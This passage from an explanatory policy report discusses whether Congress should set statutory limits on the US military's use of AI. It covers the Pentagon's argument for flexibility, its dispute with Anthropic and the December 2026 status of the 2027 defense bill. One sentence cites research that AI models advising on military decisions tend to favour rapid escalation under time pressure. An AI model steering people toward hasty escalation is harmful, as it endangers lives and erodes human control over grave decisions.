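Coons's office argues that Americans' civil liberties require "clear, statutory limits" on the military's use of AI at home. A statute has advantages over a contract because it applies to every supplier, the public can read it, and a company cannot trade it away to win business. Gillibrand told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include such protections in the 2027 act.

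The Pentagon argues that it needs flexibility to move quickly. Hegseth's strategy treats delay as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, and defense officials have warned that the military needs AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Technology also changes faster than Congress usually amends laws, so a testing rule written for the models of 2026 might make little sense for those of 2029. The department can revise a directive far more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

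This is a reasonable objection to detailed testing rules, but it is less persuasive against a short list of banned uses, which doesn't have to change with every new model. Speed itself can also be dangerous. DefenseScoop cited research suggesting that AI models advising on military decisions tend to favor rapid escalation when time is short.

Pentagon officials' main argument against Anthropic was that a private company had no business restricting lawful military operations. That objection would not apply to a limit set by Congress, which has the constitutional authority to decide what is lawful, even if the Pentagon disliked the limit.

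### The bill in December 2026

On July 14, the Senate fell short of the 60 votes it needed to move toward taking up the bill. The vote was 50 to 46, and a new motion followed on July 27 (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had still passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

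Congress had not finished the 2027 defense bill by December 3, when lawmakers were still considering whether to add stricter controls on chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). No compromise between the House and Senate texts appears to be public, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists only House materials.

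Section 1647 is intact in the Senate committee's text, but it is not law, and negotiators could still change or drop it. If they choose the House committee's approach instead, the Pentagon will write the new rules on autonomous weapons itself, as the president has ordered.
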